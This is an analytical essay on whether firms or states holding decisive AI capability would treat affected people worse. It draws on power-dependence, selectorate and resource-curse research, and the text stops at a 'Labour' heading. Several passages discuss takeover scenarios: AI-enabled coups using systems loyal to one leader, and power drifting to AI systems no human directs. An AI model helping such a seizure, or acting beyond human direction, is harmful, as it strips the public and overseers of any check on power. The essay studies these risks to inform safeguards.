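# How actors that gain decisive AI capability change their conduct toward those they affect

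## What is claimed about actors that gain decisive power?

People have argued for centuries about whether power changes how its holder treats others, and the argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). A firm, laboratory or state whose AI systems are far ahead of everyone else's might no longer need or fear the people around it. Many writers predict that it would then give less weight to those people's interests. Some expect its conduct to stay the same. Others think secure power would make it more generous, since it would have little left to fear.

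80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, lays out the pessimistic case. Within about a decade, the leading AI projects might run millions of systems that outthink people. Those systems would replace workers, so income would move from wages to the owners of capital. Large undertakings would also stop requiring large staffs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, and those people had to find the work at least acceptable. A handful of people in command of an AI workforce could act without that agreement. They could then seize institutions, grow rich enough to go around them, or interfere with what the public knows. In a slower variant, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as the economy and the state stop needing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*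 (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, also lists the risk of a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence.

Most of these claims concern what an unchecked actor *could* do. 80,000 Hours appeals to history on whether it *would*, arguing that the record shows unchecked power can lead to tyranny and atrocities. Saying that it "can" leaves open how often this happens, and whether power made the rulers worse or merely let them act as they already wished.

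### Acton's dictum

The most famous sentence on the subject comes from a letter that Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, the first letter in Acton and Creighton's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited. First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts that Creighton printed the review but objected to it in private, and Acton's letter was his reply.

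Acton's main complaint was that Creighton had called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened, though they had built the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Creighton thought historians should not look down on people in authority, but Acton refused to grant popes and kings a favourable presumption. He wrote that any presumption should run against the holders of power and grow as their power grew, because "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

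Acton was proposing a rule about the burden of proof for historians who judge the dead. His reason was that rulers escape the courts: "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." He gave examples, such as William III ordering a minister to extirpate a clan, but he made no comparison with people who never held power, so the examples cannot show that power corrupted these rulers. He also did not separate the kind of people who gain power from the effect power has on them. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority corrupts them further.

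The historian Herbert Butterfield noticed another oddity in Acton's argument, in a passage reproduced in Eliohs, an online library of historiography. If power corrupts, that might excuse a ruler as much as condemn him, yet Acton used it as the reason to make no allowance for rulers.

Creighton replied four days later, conceding a good deal but offering a rival explanation. He asked whether tolerance is a virtue in the person who shows it or only "a recognition of a necessity arising from an equilibrium of parties". He suspected it was usually the latter, and admitted he was not sure how two of his own contemporaries would treat him if they were in a majority. He thought men in power generally cannot sink below a certain point with impunity. On this account, a persecutor and a tolerant man may have the same character but face different opponents. Acton and Creighton had found the main line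 of disagreement, but had only anecdotes to settle it.

### A rule for separating the explanations

Four terms make the disagreement more exact.

- *Decisive capability* is an advantage large enough that those affected cannot stop, punish or replace the actor that holds it.
- *Those affected* are the users, workers, suppliers, rivals, critics, bystanders, citizens and foreign states whose interests the actor's choices change.
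- *Weight on others* is how much an actor counts a unit of someone else's gain or loss against a unit of its own, for its own sake and not for fear of consequences. A weight of 1 means that a stranger's loss counts as much as the actor's own. A weight of 0 means indifference.
- *Leverage* is the cost that those affected, or courts, voters and allies on their behalf, can impose on the actor.

An actor then takes a harmful step if

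g − w × h − r > 0

where g is what the actor gains, h is the harm to others, w is its weight on others and r is the cost it expects them to impose. All the quantities except w are in the same unit, say millions of dollars.

Suppose a company could gain 100 from a step that costs its users 150, and it weighs their losses at 0.2 times its own, so it counts their loss as 30. If it expects the users to impose a cost of 80 on it, by leaving or by suing, the sum is 100 − 30 − 80 = −10 and the company refrains. If the users then lose their alternatives and this expected cost, r, falls to 20, the sum becomes 100 − 30 − 20 = +50 and the company proceeds. Its values are the same in both cases, so anyone who had attributed years of good behavior to good character would have been wrong.

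A change of values can produce the same step. If r stays at 80 and the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the sum is 100 − 7.5 − 80 = +12.5. An outsider who sees only the step cannot tell whether the company's values changed or its users lost their leverage. Restoring the users' leverage would show which had happened, because a company with a weight of 0.2 would stop and one with a weight of 0.05 would continue.

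The prediction of no change also fits the rule. A company with a weight above two-thirds refuses this step even when r is zero, because it counts the harm as greater than the gain.

The optimistic prediction, that a very rich actor may give a great deal away even if it cares very little about others, rests on the same arithmetic. An actor that puts a weight of only 0.01 on others' welfare values a benefit to them of 1,000 at 10. If it has to give up 1 to provide that benefit, it comes out 9 ahead by its own measure. But the same actor counts the users' loss of 150 as only 1.5, so it takes the harmful step, which gains it 100, unless they can impose a penalty of at least 98.5. A large gift is therefore poor evidence that an actor puts a high weight on others, since an actor with a low weight may both give generously and harm people when it gains by doing so.

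The rule gives an actor a single weight for everyone it affects, although most actors care more about some people than others. It also doesn't account for actors who refuse certain acts whatever the gain. Because r is an expected loss, a 40% chance of losing 200 counts as 80, and an actor can lower r by hiding what it does as well as by growing stronger.

### Five effects

Five mechanisms could link power to conduct, and they imply different remedies.

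- *Dependence effect*: conduct worsens because the actor needs people less and they lose leverage, though its weight on them is unchanged.
- *Corruption effect*: holding power lowers the holder's weight on others.
- *Revelation effect*: power removes restraint and shows a weight on others that was there before.
- *Selection effect*: those who win power already had a different weight on others from those who did not.
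- *Security effect*: conduct improves because a holder of safe power has nothing to fear and can be generous cheaply.

Creighton's remark about tolerance describes dependence. Acton's dictum describes corruption, and his aside about great men looks more like selection.

Dependence and revelation are easy to confuse because the weight stays fixed under both. They differ in what observers learn. When r was 80, companies with weights of 0.9 and 0.2 both refrained, and nobody could tell them apart. Once r fell to 20, the company at 0.2 went ahead and the company at 0.9 still refused (100 − 135 − 20 = −55). The loss of leverage changed the conduct of one company but revealed the values of both, and it reflected well on the company at 0.9. Several effects may also occur at once, as when a ruthless person wins office, grows more callous in it, and faces fewer critics each year.

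### How far any AI actor has such an advantage

Commentary on AI often conflates three kinds of advantage. A market lead means more customers or revenue than rivals. A capability lead means better models. Decisive capability means nobody can restrain the holder. A company may have both a market lead and a capability lead and still be far from decisive capability.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he was uneasy at the concentration of power "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He was mostly talking about economic power. The same article describes a trillion-dollar sell-off of software shares after Anthropic released a set of business tools, which is a large effect on bystanders. Still, no company today earns as much as 1% of GDP, according to 80,000 Hours, and customers, courts and governments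 can still act against one that does harm.

Capability leads among frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day, have been short. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ranks models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 more models took the top place, and the median stay was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the turnover among companies, because a developer often overtakes itself. OpenAI, for example, led for 194 days in a row, 96 with o1-mini and then 98 with o1. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

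The autumn of 2026 brought more of the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Since the top score has risen by Epoch AI's estimate at 14 points a year, two points amount to less than two months of progress. By late November both companies had newer models out, and the identity of the leader depended on the test:

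- Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 on a composite index of work, coding, science and general tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That score came at maximum effort. One setting lower, wrote thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, "everyone is tied at 62".
- GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, in the results of Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.
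- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the blind user votes on the website Arena, where Fable 5.2 stood seventh, as 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported.

Even the leading AI companies still need staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. As long as models fall short of that standard, workers keep some leverage over the companies that build them.

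Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also matter because developers cannot take them back from people who already hold copies. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in May that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, up from three months in their October 2025 estimate. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its own index in October 2026, the open-weight gap rose from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase probably reflects the change in the index, since 60% of it now rests on private test sets or held-out answers. But the 12-point figure is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was counted as open although its weights had not yet been released, so the gap for models people could download was at least as large.

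The United States holds the only lead that has lasted. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A foreign state worried about American conduct therefore has less reason to be reassured by these figures than a customer choosing between two American suppliers.

Public rankings also miss what developers hold back. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Close competition mainly affects whether those affected can replace an actor, while their ability to stop or punish it depends on courts and governments. If all the leading developers did the same harmful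 thing, switching between them would give users no leverage.

On this evidence, no AI developer has decisive capability over its customers or over governments at the end of 2026. The disagreement is about how long that will last. 80,000 Hours argues that the first project to automate AI research could turn a modest lead into a lasting one, because its systems would build better successors faster than rivals could catch up. It also grants that this feedback might fizzle out, or that cheaper methods might give many actors equally strong AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, because the change could be fast, agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before it starts. One reason, under the decision rule, is that those affected can bargain while r is still high. An actor that later finds r near zero will keep the bargain only if it gives enough weight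 to others, or if the agreement itself preserved some way to make keeping it in the actor's interest.

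## Why might an actor that no longer needs people care less about them?

Decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, social scientists developed versions of the dependence effect, in which an actor treats people worse because it no longer needs them.

An actor's need for people affects two terms in the decision rule: r, the loss people can impose on the actor, and g, the actor's own gain. Suppose a state could save 100 by closing schools but would later lose 130 in taxes, because less educated people earn less. Its gain from closing them is −30, so the schools stay open even if parents have no way to punish the state (r = 0) and the state gives their welfare no weight (w = 0). If the state's revenue came from machines instead, the loss of 130 would vanish, g would become +100, and the state would close the schools. The parents' leverage would be zero in both cases, but the state would no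 longer need the taxes their children would have paid.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that calling someone powerful means little until one adds "over whom". He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B strongly wants what A can provide, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere. A's dependence on B works the same way, so A has the advantage when B needs A more than A needs B.

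Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and who take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now has an alternative, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why.

An employer that can use AI in place of staff depends less on them, while they need their wages as much as before. Emerson thought such unequal relations were unstable, and he listed four ways back towards balance. The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger offers, find it elsewhere, give the stronger something it comes to value more, such as status, or join with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives. Trade unions rely on the last of these. A strike works when the employer can't get the work done another way. If capable AI could do the work, strikers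 would also need to stop the employer from using it, which would probably take legislation.

A ruler whose machines meet every material need might still want admiration from real people. Emerson counted support for a person's ego among the things people depend on others for, and noted that prestige is easy to give. The ruler's desire for admiration would give people some leverage, but a few hundred flatterers can be enough to satisfy it.

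Emerson's paper offers modest direct evidence. In two experiments, people conformed more to a group when they were more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. This supports the link between alternatives and independence in small groups, but it is weak evidence about states. Emerson also observed that weaker parties often change their values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, which makes a lack of complaints poor evidence of good treatment.

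### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation treats badly can leave (exit) or complain (voice). His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* dealt mostly with consumers, and its implications for the state were unclear, according to *The Essential Hirschman*. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) rebuilt the idea as a general model of political situations in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*.

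In a simple version of the game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, put up with it, or complain. If the citizen complains, the government can either return what it took or ignore the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen can still leave. Let L be the value to the government of keeping the citizen's support.

- If the government gives way, it ends up with L.
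- If it ignores a citizen who then leaves, it ends up with 1.
- If it ignores a citizen who stays anyway, it ends up with 1 + L.

So the government gives way only when the citizen would really leave and L is greater than 1, meaning the government would mind enough to try to prevent it. AI can therefore weaken the citizen without making it harder to leave. If machines replace most of what a taxpayer contributes, L might fall from 2 to 0.3, and the government would then let go of a citizen it would once have tried to keep.

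### How many supporters a ruler needs

Citizens also matter to rulers as supporters. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists developed, assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in who leads. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader can't do without. It might be half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a junta. The leader spends a budget on public goods, such as roads and courts, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, which go only to the coalition, and keeps the rest.

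Suppose a ruler can either divide a budget of 1,000 among the members of a supporting coalition or spend it on public goods worth 1 to every person in the country. Members of a coalition of 10 would get 100 each, so they prefer the money by a factor of 100, while a coalition of 100,000 prefers the public goods by the same factor because each member's share would be only 0.01. Two equally selfish rulers would therefore govern very differently if one relied on the small coalition and the other on the large one. In this example, the switch comes at a coalition of 1,000, where each member's share is worth the same as the public goods.

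The ratio W/S determines how loyal the coalition is. A supporter who defects to a challenger can't be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition. If the challenger fills it at random from the selectorate, the chance of a place is W/S. With a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 20, that chance is one half, so a place worth 100 has an expected value of 50, and the ruler must pay each supporter slightly more than that. With a selectorate of 1,000 the chance drops to 1%, and anything above 1 keeps them loyal. The ruler can then hold on to office for little more than 10 in total and keep nearly 990. (This leaves out any extra that the challenger might offer at the start to win people over.)

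If AI systems can staff the army, the police and the tax office, a ruler needs fewer human supporters, and rewarding them privately becomes a cheaper way to stay in power than providing public goods. If AI also does the productive work, the budget stops depending on healthy and educated people, so the ruler no longer needs public goods as an investment either.

In the same model, AI could also make public goods more attractive than private payments. If it made public goods so cheap that 1,000 bought benefits worth 200 to each person, even the ten cronies would prefer them to 100 each in cash. A larger budget alone wouldn't have this effect, since it would raise the value of the public goods and the cash payments in proportion.

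In the model, where election results are binding, the law sets W, the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power, regardless of who does the work. If machines replaced every worker in such a country, the leader would still need about half the voters. Anyone who expects AI to make governments indifferent therefore has to explain how a fall in the economic or military need for people would shrink W.

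### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the case by analogy with states that live on oil or minerals. They say such states often neglect their citizens because the revenue comes from natural resources rather than from their citizens. Their argument has roughly five premises.

1. Powerful actors look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can affect whether the actor keeps power, through votes or credible threats.
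2. AI will come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
3. Competition will force employers to use it. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, 20% faster and 10% better. A firm that keeps its juniors anyway loses to one that doesn't.
4. Income will then come from AI. States will tax AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and companies will sell to each other and to governments.
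5. Over the long run, institutions follow incentives.

If all five hold, schools, salaries and welfare payments stop earning a return, and people depend at best on charity. In response to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine accept that the demand may survive but doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart", which amounts to setting w near zero. Yet elsewhere they give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral and political change since the Enlightenment, growing wealth and technology, and incentives. They expect AI to help with wealth and technology, have a complicated effect on moral and political change, and remove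 the incentives. How far conduct would worsen therefore depends on how much of the past improvement came from incentives, and they don't estimate that share.

Their argument doesn't strictly need w to be zero, however. They point out that companies routinely fire people their managers like. A manager may put real weight on a colleague's welfare and still judge that the firm can't afford to keep them.

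The second premise is also uncertain. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, who guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance before 2125. They list barriers that could slow the change, including regulation, unions, high costs and work that relies on prestige or personal relationships. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the prevailing view among AI researchers is that AI will create jobs and raise wages, although they worry about a long period of hardship first.

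### Disempowerment that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shares much of this reasoning but puts less weight on anyone's decisions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, boycotting or striking, and partly because they run on human labour and thought, which keeps them serving people without anyone intending it. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so most of the economy consists of people making things for other people. The paper argues that the effect of this dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

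They describe three ways that states depend on people, each of which AI could weaken. Governments need productive citizens to pay taxes, police and soldiers who can refuse orders and whose families live among the public, and officials and judges to interpret the law, often with some discretion. As AI takes over this work, a government has fewer reasons to keep the public content, and it also gets better at spotting unrest early.

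One part of society could try to correct another, for instance if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. A basic income relieves poverty, but it also makes citizens more dependent on the government without making the government more dependent on them. By Emerson's equation, this increases the government's power over them.

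Kulveit and colleagues' argument differs from the intelligence curse in who ends up in charge. In Drago and Laine's version, companies and states keep their power and stop sharing the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues think power may pass to AI systems that no human effectively directs, because close human oversight would be too slow to compete. A chief executive could then be as powerless as the staff. In that case, no actor's concern for others would matter much, so having leaders of better character would help little.

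### Seizing power without helpers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the point about cooperation to coups. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. AI systems able to fight and administer would remove that obstacle, especially if their builders made them loyal to one leader or if a few people had sole access to the most capable ones. This adds a step missing from selectorate theory. A constitution may say that a leader needs the support of half the voters, but people enforce the constitution, and a leader who can do without them may be able to ignore it.

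Drago and Laine are less sure of the overall effect. A coup by an automated army would need fewer people to go along with it, but software could also enforce limits on who may give which orders more strictly than social norms do now. They leave open which would matter more.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter who does without human helpers has to trust the AI, and can't easily use people to keep it in check. This dependence on the AI is a risk for the plotter, but it protects the public only if the AI, or whoever can still control it, refuses to take part.

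### Would votes and laws outlast economic need?

Norway is the strongest evidence that an actor could keep caring about people it no longer needs. It was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine accept the example but say few countries could follow it, because few have such institutions and building them takes a long time. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

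*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) presents a formal model in which leaders who faced no institutional limits before their state came to rely on resource income have little incentive to create any afterwards. If AI income works the same way, citizens can't count on winning new protections once the money has arrived. The result is less informative about protections already in place, which people in established democracies would be relying on.

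Kulveit and colleagues doubt that existing protections would remain effective. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws. This is possible, but the shift would take time, and voters could still legally remove the government while it was happening. Whether they would do so in time depends on politics, which neither economic model covers.

Property rights could also outlast the need for labour, but they would protect people unequally. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies would grow richer as wages fell, while someone with no savings would have little for those rights to protect. Drago and Laine expect those who own capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage. They think large-scale redistribution is unlikely because past reductions in inequality mostly followed wars, revolutions, state collapse or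 plagues.

Taxes are the part of the argument that economists have put into a formula. Irwin and colleagues reproduce one by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, under 10% when it is 90%, and about 1% when it is 99%. The formula shows how labour could stop funding the state, but the claim that a state with other income would treat people worse still rests on the comparison with oil states.

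To replace the revenue, Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies bill for the use of their models. They want governments to pass such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to. A token tax could pay for schools and pensions, but it wouldn't by itself give the state a reason to provide them. Because it would fall on final consumption, it might make people useful to the treasury as consumers. That works only if they have money from somewhere other than the state, since a government gains nothing by taxing back its own payments.

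### Would competition among owners help?

Competition protects people who have something the competitors want. Drago and Laine describe technology companies that offered engineers free meals, laundry and pool tables because engineers were scarce and rivals were bidding for them. If nobody needs engineers, the bidding stops, however many companies there are. Companies might not compete for people as customers either, because people without wages have little to spend, and much of the economy could consist of companies selling land, energy and computing power to one another.

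Competition can also disadvantage generous actors. Drago and Laine suggest that a country which taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind its rivals. They draw on a 2024 model by McInnes and colleagues in which states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive against other states. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so they favoured a small warrior elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, which spread power more widely. On this view, AI might favour a small elite, as bronze did.

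All this weakens the hope that the close race among AI developers will protect people. The race lets customers switch developers, but it also gives each company a reason to cut staff it could do without. An actor that had beaten all its rivals would be free of that pressure and could choose to be generous. Drago and Laine consider this possibility but reject relying on it, because nobody would have any recourse if the winner or its successor turned out to be corrupt.

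Rivalry might still help people, because rival owners sometimes need public support, and a politician who promises to tax one group of owners may find allies in another. This keeps W large only while public support affects who wins.

### Could AI make citizens stronger?

Drago and Laine's remedy depends on this. They want developers to build AI that increases what individuals can do, to align it with its users, and to spread control over it widely. They also favour defences against AI-enabled disasters, partly because fear of such disasters gives governments a reason to centralise control. They are more doubtful about AI tools that help large groups coordinate, which they expect to arrive after AI has begun to replace workers.

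Wide access to AI would open one of Emerson's four routes. A person with a capable model that runs on her own hardware depends less on any one company for advice, software or legal help, so that company has less power over her. This route is already partly available, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. But it doesn't make the company need her, so she is in no better position to get a wage or a share of the profits from it.

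Access to an AI model also doesn't protect people from force. Citizens could use AI to expose abuses, bring lawsuits and organise protests, but a government with far more computing power could use it for surveillance. Drago and Laine acknowledge that some autocrats have built welfare states because they feared revolt, but doubt that this would happen with AI. The ruler could return to repression once the danger passed, and a state with cheap drones and near-total surveillance might have little to fear from an uprising. If they are right, the spread of AI helps citizens most where courts and elections already restrain the government, since a lawsuit or a campaign needs an institution that will act on it.

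## Do governments that need their people less serve them worse?

Governments have mostly needed their people for taxes, soldiers and work. Each of these needs has risen and fallen over time, so researchers can check whether governments treated people worse when they needed them less.

### Oil money

Political scientists call a country that depends on income from oil or minerals a rentier state, and they call the supposed damage to its politics the resource curse. The name "intelligence curse" and much of the evidence for the idea come from research on these countries.

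Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later than one would predict from their earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A rise in oil reliance of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries differ, went with a loss of 0.49 points. For a state as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, the loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its proceeds mostly go to private sellers rather than the treasury.

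Ross describes several ways that oil could hold back democracy. People who pay little tax may demand less say over what the government does, and the government can use its oil money to buy supporters or hire more police. Of these, only low taxation reflects a state that needs its people less, and its effect on demands for democracy is disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East had set off revolts but no pressure for democracy.

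A democracy score mostly records whether people can criticise and remove their rulers, so it measures people's leverage better than how well a government treats them. Ross's estimate also depends on what he compares. When he allowed for whatever else is distinctive about the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect was no longer significant.

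Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income grew. It found no such tendency. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, eight followed the pattern that the resource curse predicts and 19 followed the opposite pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Before the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If the curse works through money that reaches the state, it should appear only after this shift.

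After 1980, oil-rich countries were less likely to become democratic than countries with little oil. From 1940 to 1980, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was similar in both groups, at 1.74% in oil-rich countries and 1.67% in the others. From 1981 to 2002, it was 1.56% in oil-rich countries and 3.70% in the others. At those later rates, a country would have a 29% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years if it were oil-rich, and a 56% chance if it had little oil. Andersen and Ross also note that Haber and Menaldo had mostly tracked oil countries over time without comparing them to others. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but by less and more slowly than the rest of the world.

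The effect within countries is fairly small, however. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the curse is assumed to begin in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to begin in 1984. The estimate is rough, because it changes this much when the start date moves by four years. Lall reran the analysis with a method that fills in missing data and also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations.

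If oil income weakens citizens, they should gain power when it declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose output peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests increased and elections became more competitive. Killings and torture by the state didn't decline until about ten years after the peak, well after elections had improved. Even then, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

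Reviews of the field agree on some relationship between oil and democracy but disagree about how general it is. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled earlier results and found a negative link that varied considerably by region and institutions. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) argues that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may be an illusion. Small principalities without oil tended not to survive as separate states, so there is no oil-poor equivalent of Kuwait to compare it with.

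State oil revenue has probably helped autocracies last, at least since about 1980. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is much weaker, and Andersen and Ross themselves cite studies that find no average effect on existing democracies.

### Are the citizens of oil states poor?

People who compare AI to oil often make a claim about living standards as well as democracy. Irwin and colleagues write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, "yet most of their citizens live in abject poverty", because the state has no reason to look after them.

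This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, two of the three countries. Their citizens lack political power far more than they lack money. The World Bank classes both countries as high-income, meaning an average income above roughly $14,000 a year. An average can hide a good deal of hardship, but both governments have also given citizens free schooling and health care, subsidised fuel and a great many public jobs.

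The claim comes closer to the truth for Venezuela. A household survey by the Andrés Bello Catholic University found about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty in 2021. But the country's oil output had fallen by more than three-quarters between 2013 and 2020, and a state that has lost so much of its income is a poor example of a rich state neglecting people it can afford to help. Smith and Waldner note that oil money arguably helped pay for Venezuelan democracy during the earlier decades of plentiful oil.

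The analogy with AI therefore needs correcting, because states that could live without their citizens' taxes have often denied them a vote but have not always left them poor. Rulers who can't be voted out can still fear a revolt, so Gulf spending doesn't prove that they are generous. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

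Norway had much more in place before its oil arrived. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued that its existing civil service resisted pressure to spend too fast and kept people from using political connections to get at the money (discussed in Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026, *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*). The country was also already rich enough that its government felt no urgent need for a new source of revenue.

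Ross's model shows a similar contrast between poorer and richer countries. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. Over five years, it would lose 0.93 points on the democracy scale if its average income were $800 a year, but only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Comparing municipalities within Brazil is a better test than comparing Norway with Venezuela, which differ in too many other ways. A federal formula divides offshore oil royalties among Brazilian municipalities by location and population, so local politicians can't influence how much they get. Bhavnani and colleagues compared about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election mainly where local institutions were weak. Mayors in those places hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. The money made less difference where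 courts, councils and auditors could check the mayors.

### Soldiers

Mass armies made governments depend more directly on ordinary men. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) compared top income tax rates in countries that raised mass armies for the First World War with rates in countries that didn't. Rates rose far more in the countries that mobilised. The American increase was among the steepest, from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) examined inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. Mass mobilisation again predicted higher taxes on the rich, while extending the vote made little difference.

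Scheve and Stasavage think the rich paid so much more tax than everyone else in wartime because politicians argued that if the state conscripted the poor to fight, it was only fair to conscript the wealth of the rich too. In their view, the cost of war alone doesn't explain that difference. On this account, the state's need for soldiers mattered partly because it changed what voters thought the rich owed, and soldiers didn't have to threaten the government for this to happen.

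Military service has also helped people win the vote. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population bears arms. Britain fits this pattern. About two in five British men had no vote before the First World War, and many of them fought in it. A 1918 law gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30, raising the electorate from under 8 million to over 21 million.

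Many governments have conscripted people without giving them political power. Prussia had universal military service from 1814 but kept a voting system weighted towards the rich until 1918. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Soldiers seem to have gained most where parties and newspapers were already able to use their service as grounds for demanding political power.

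The need for mass armies began falling long before AI. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) covers 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concludes that railways made huge armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Rich democracies have not taken the vote away from anyone as a result, but top tax rates have fallen a long way since the 1950s, as Scheve and Stasavage's account would predict.

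### Labour

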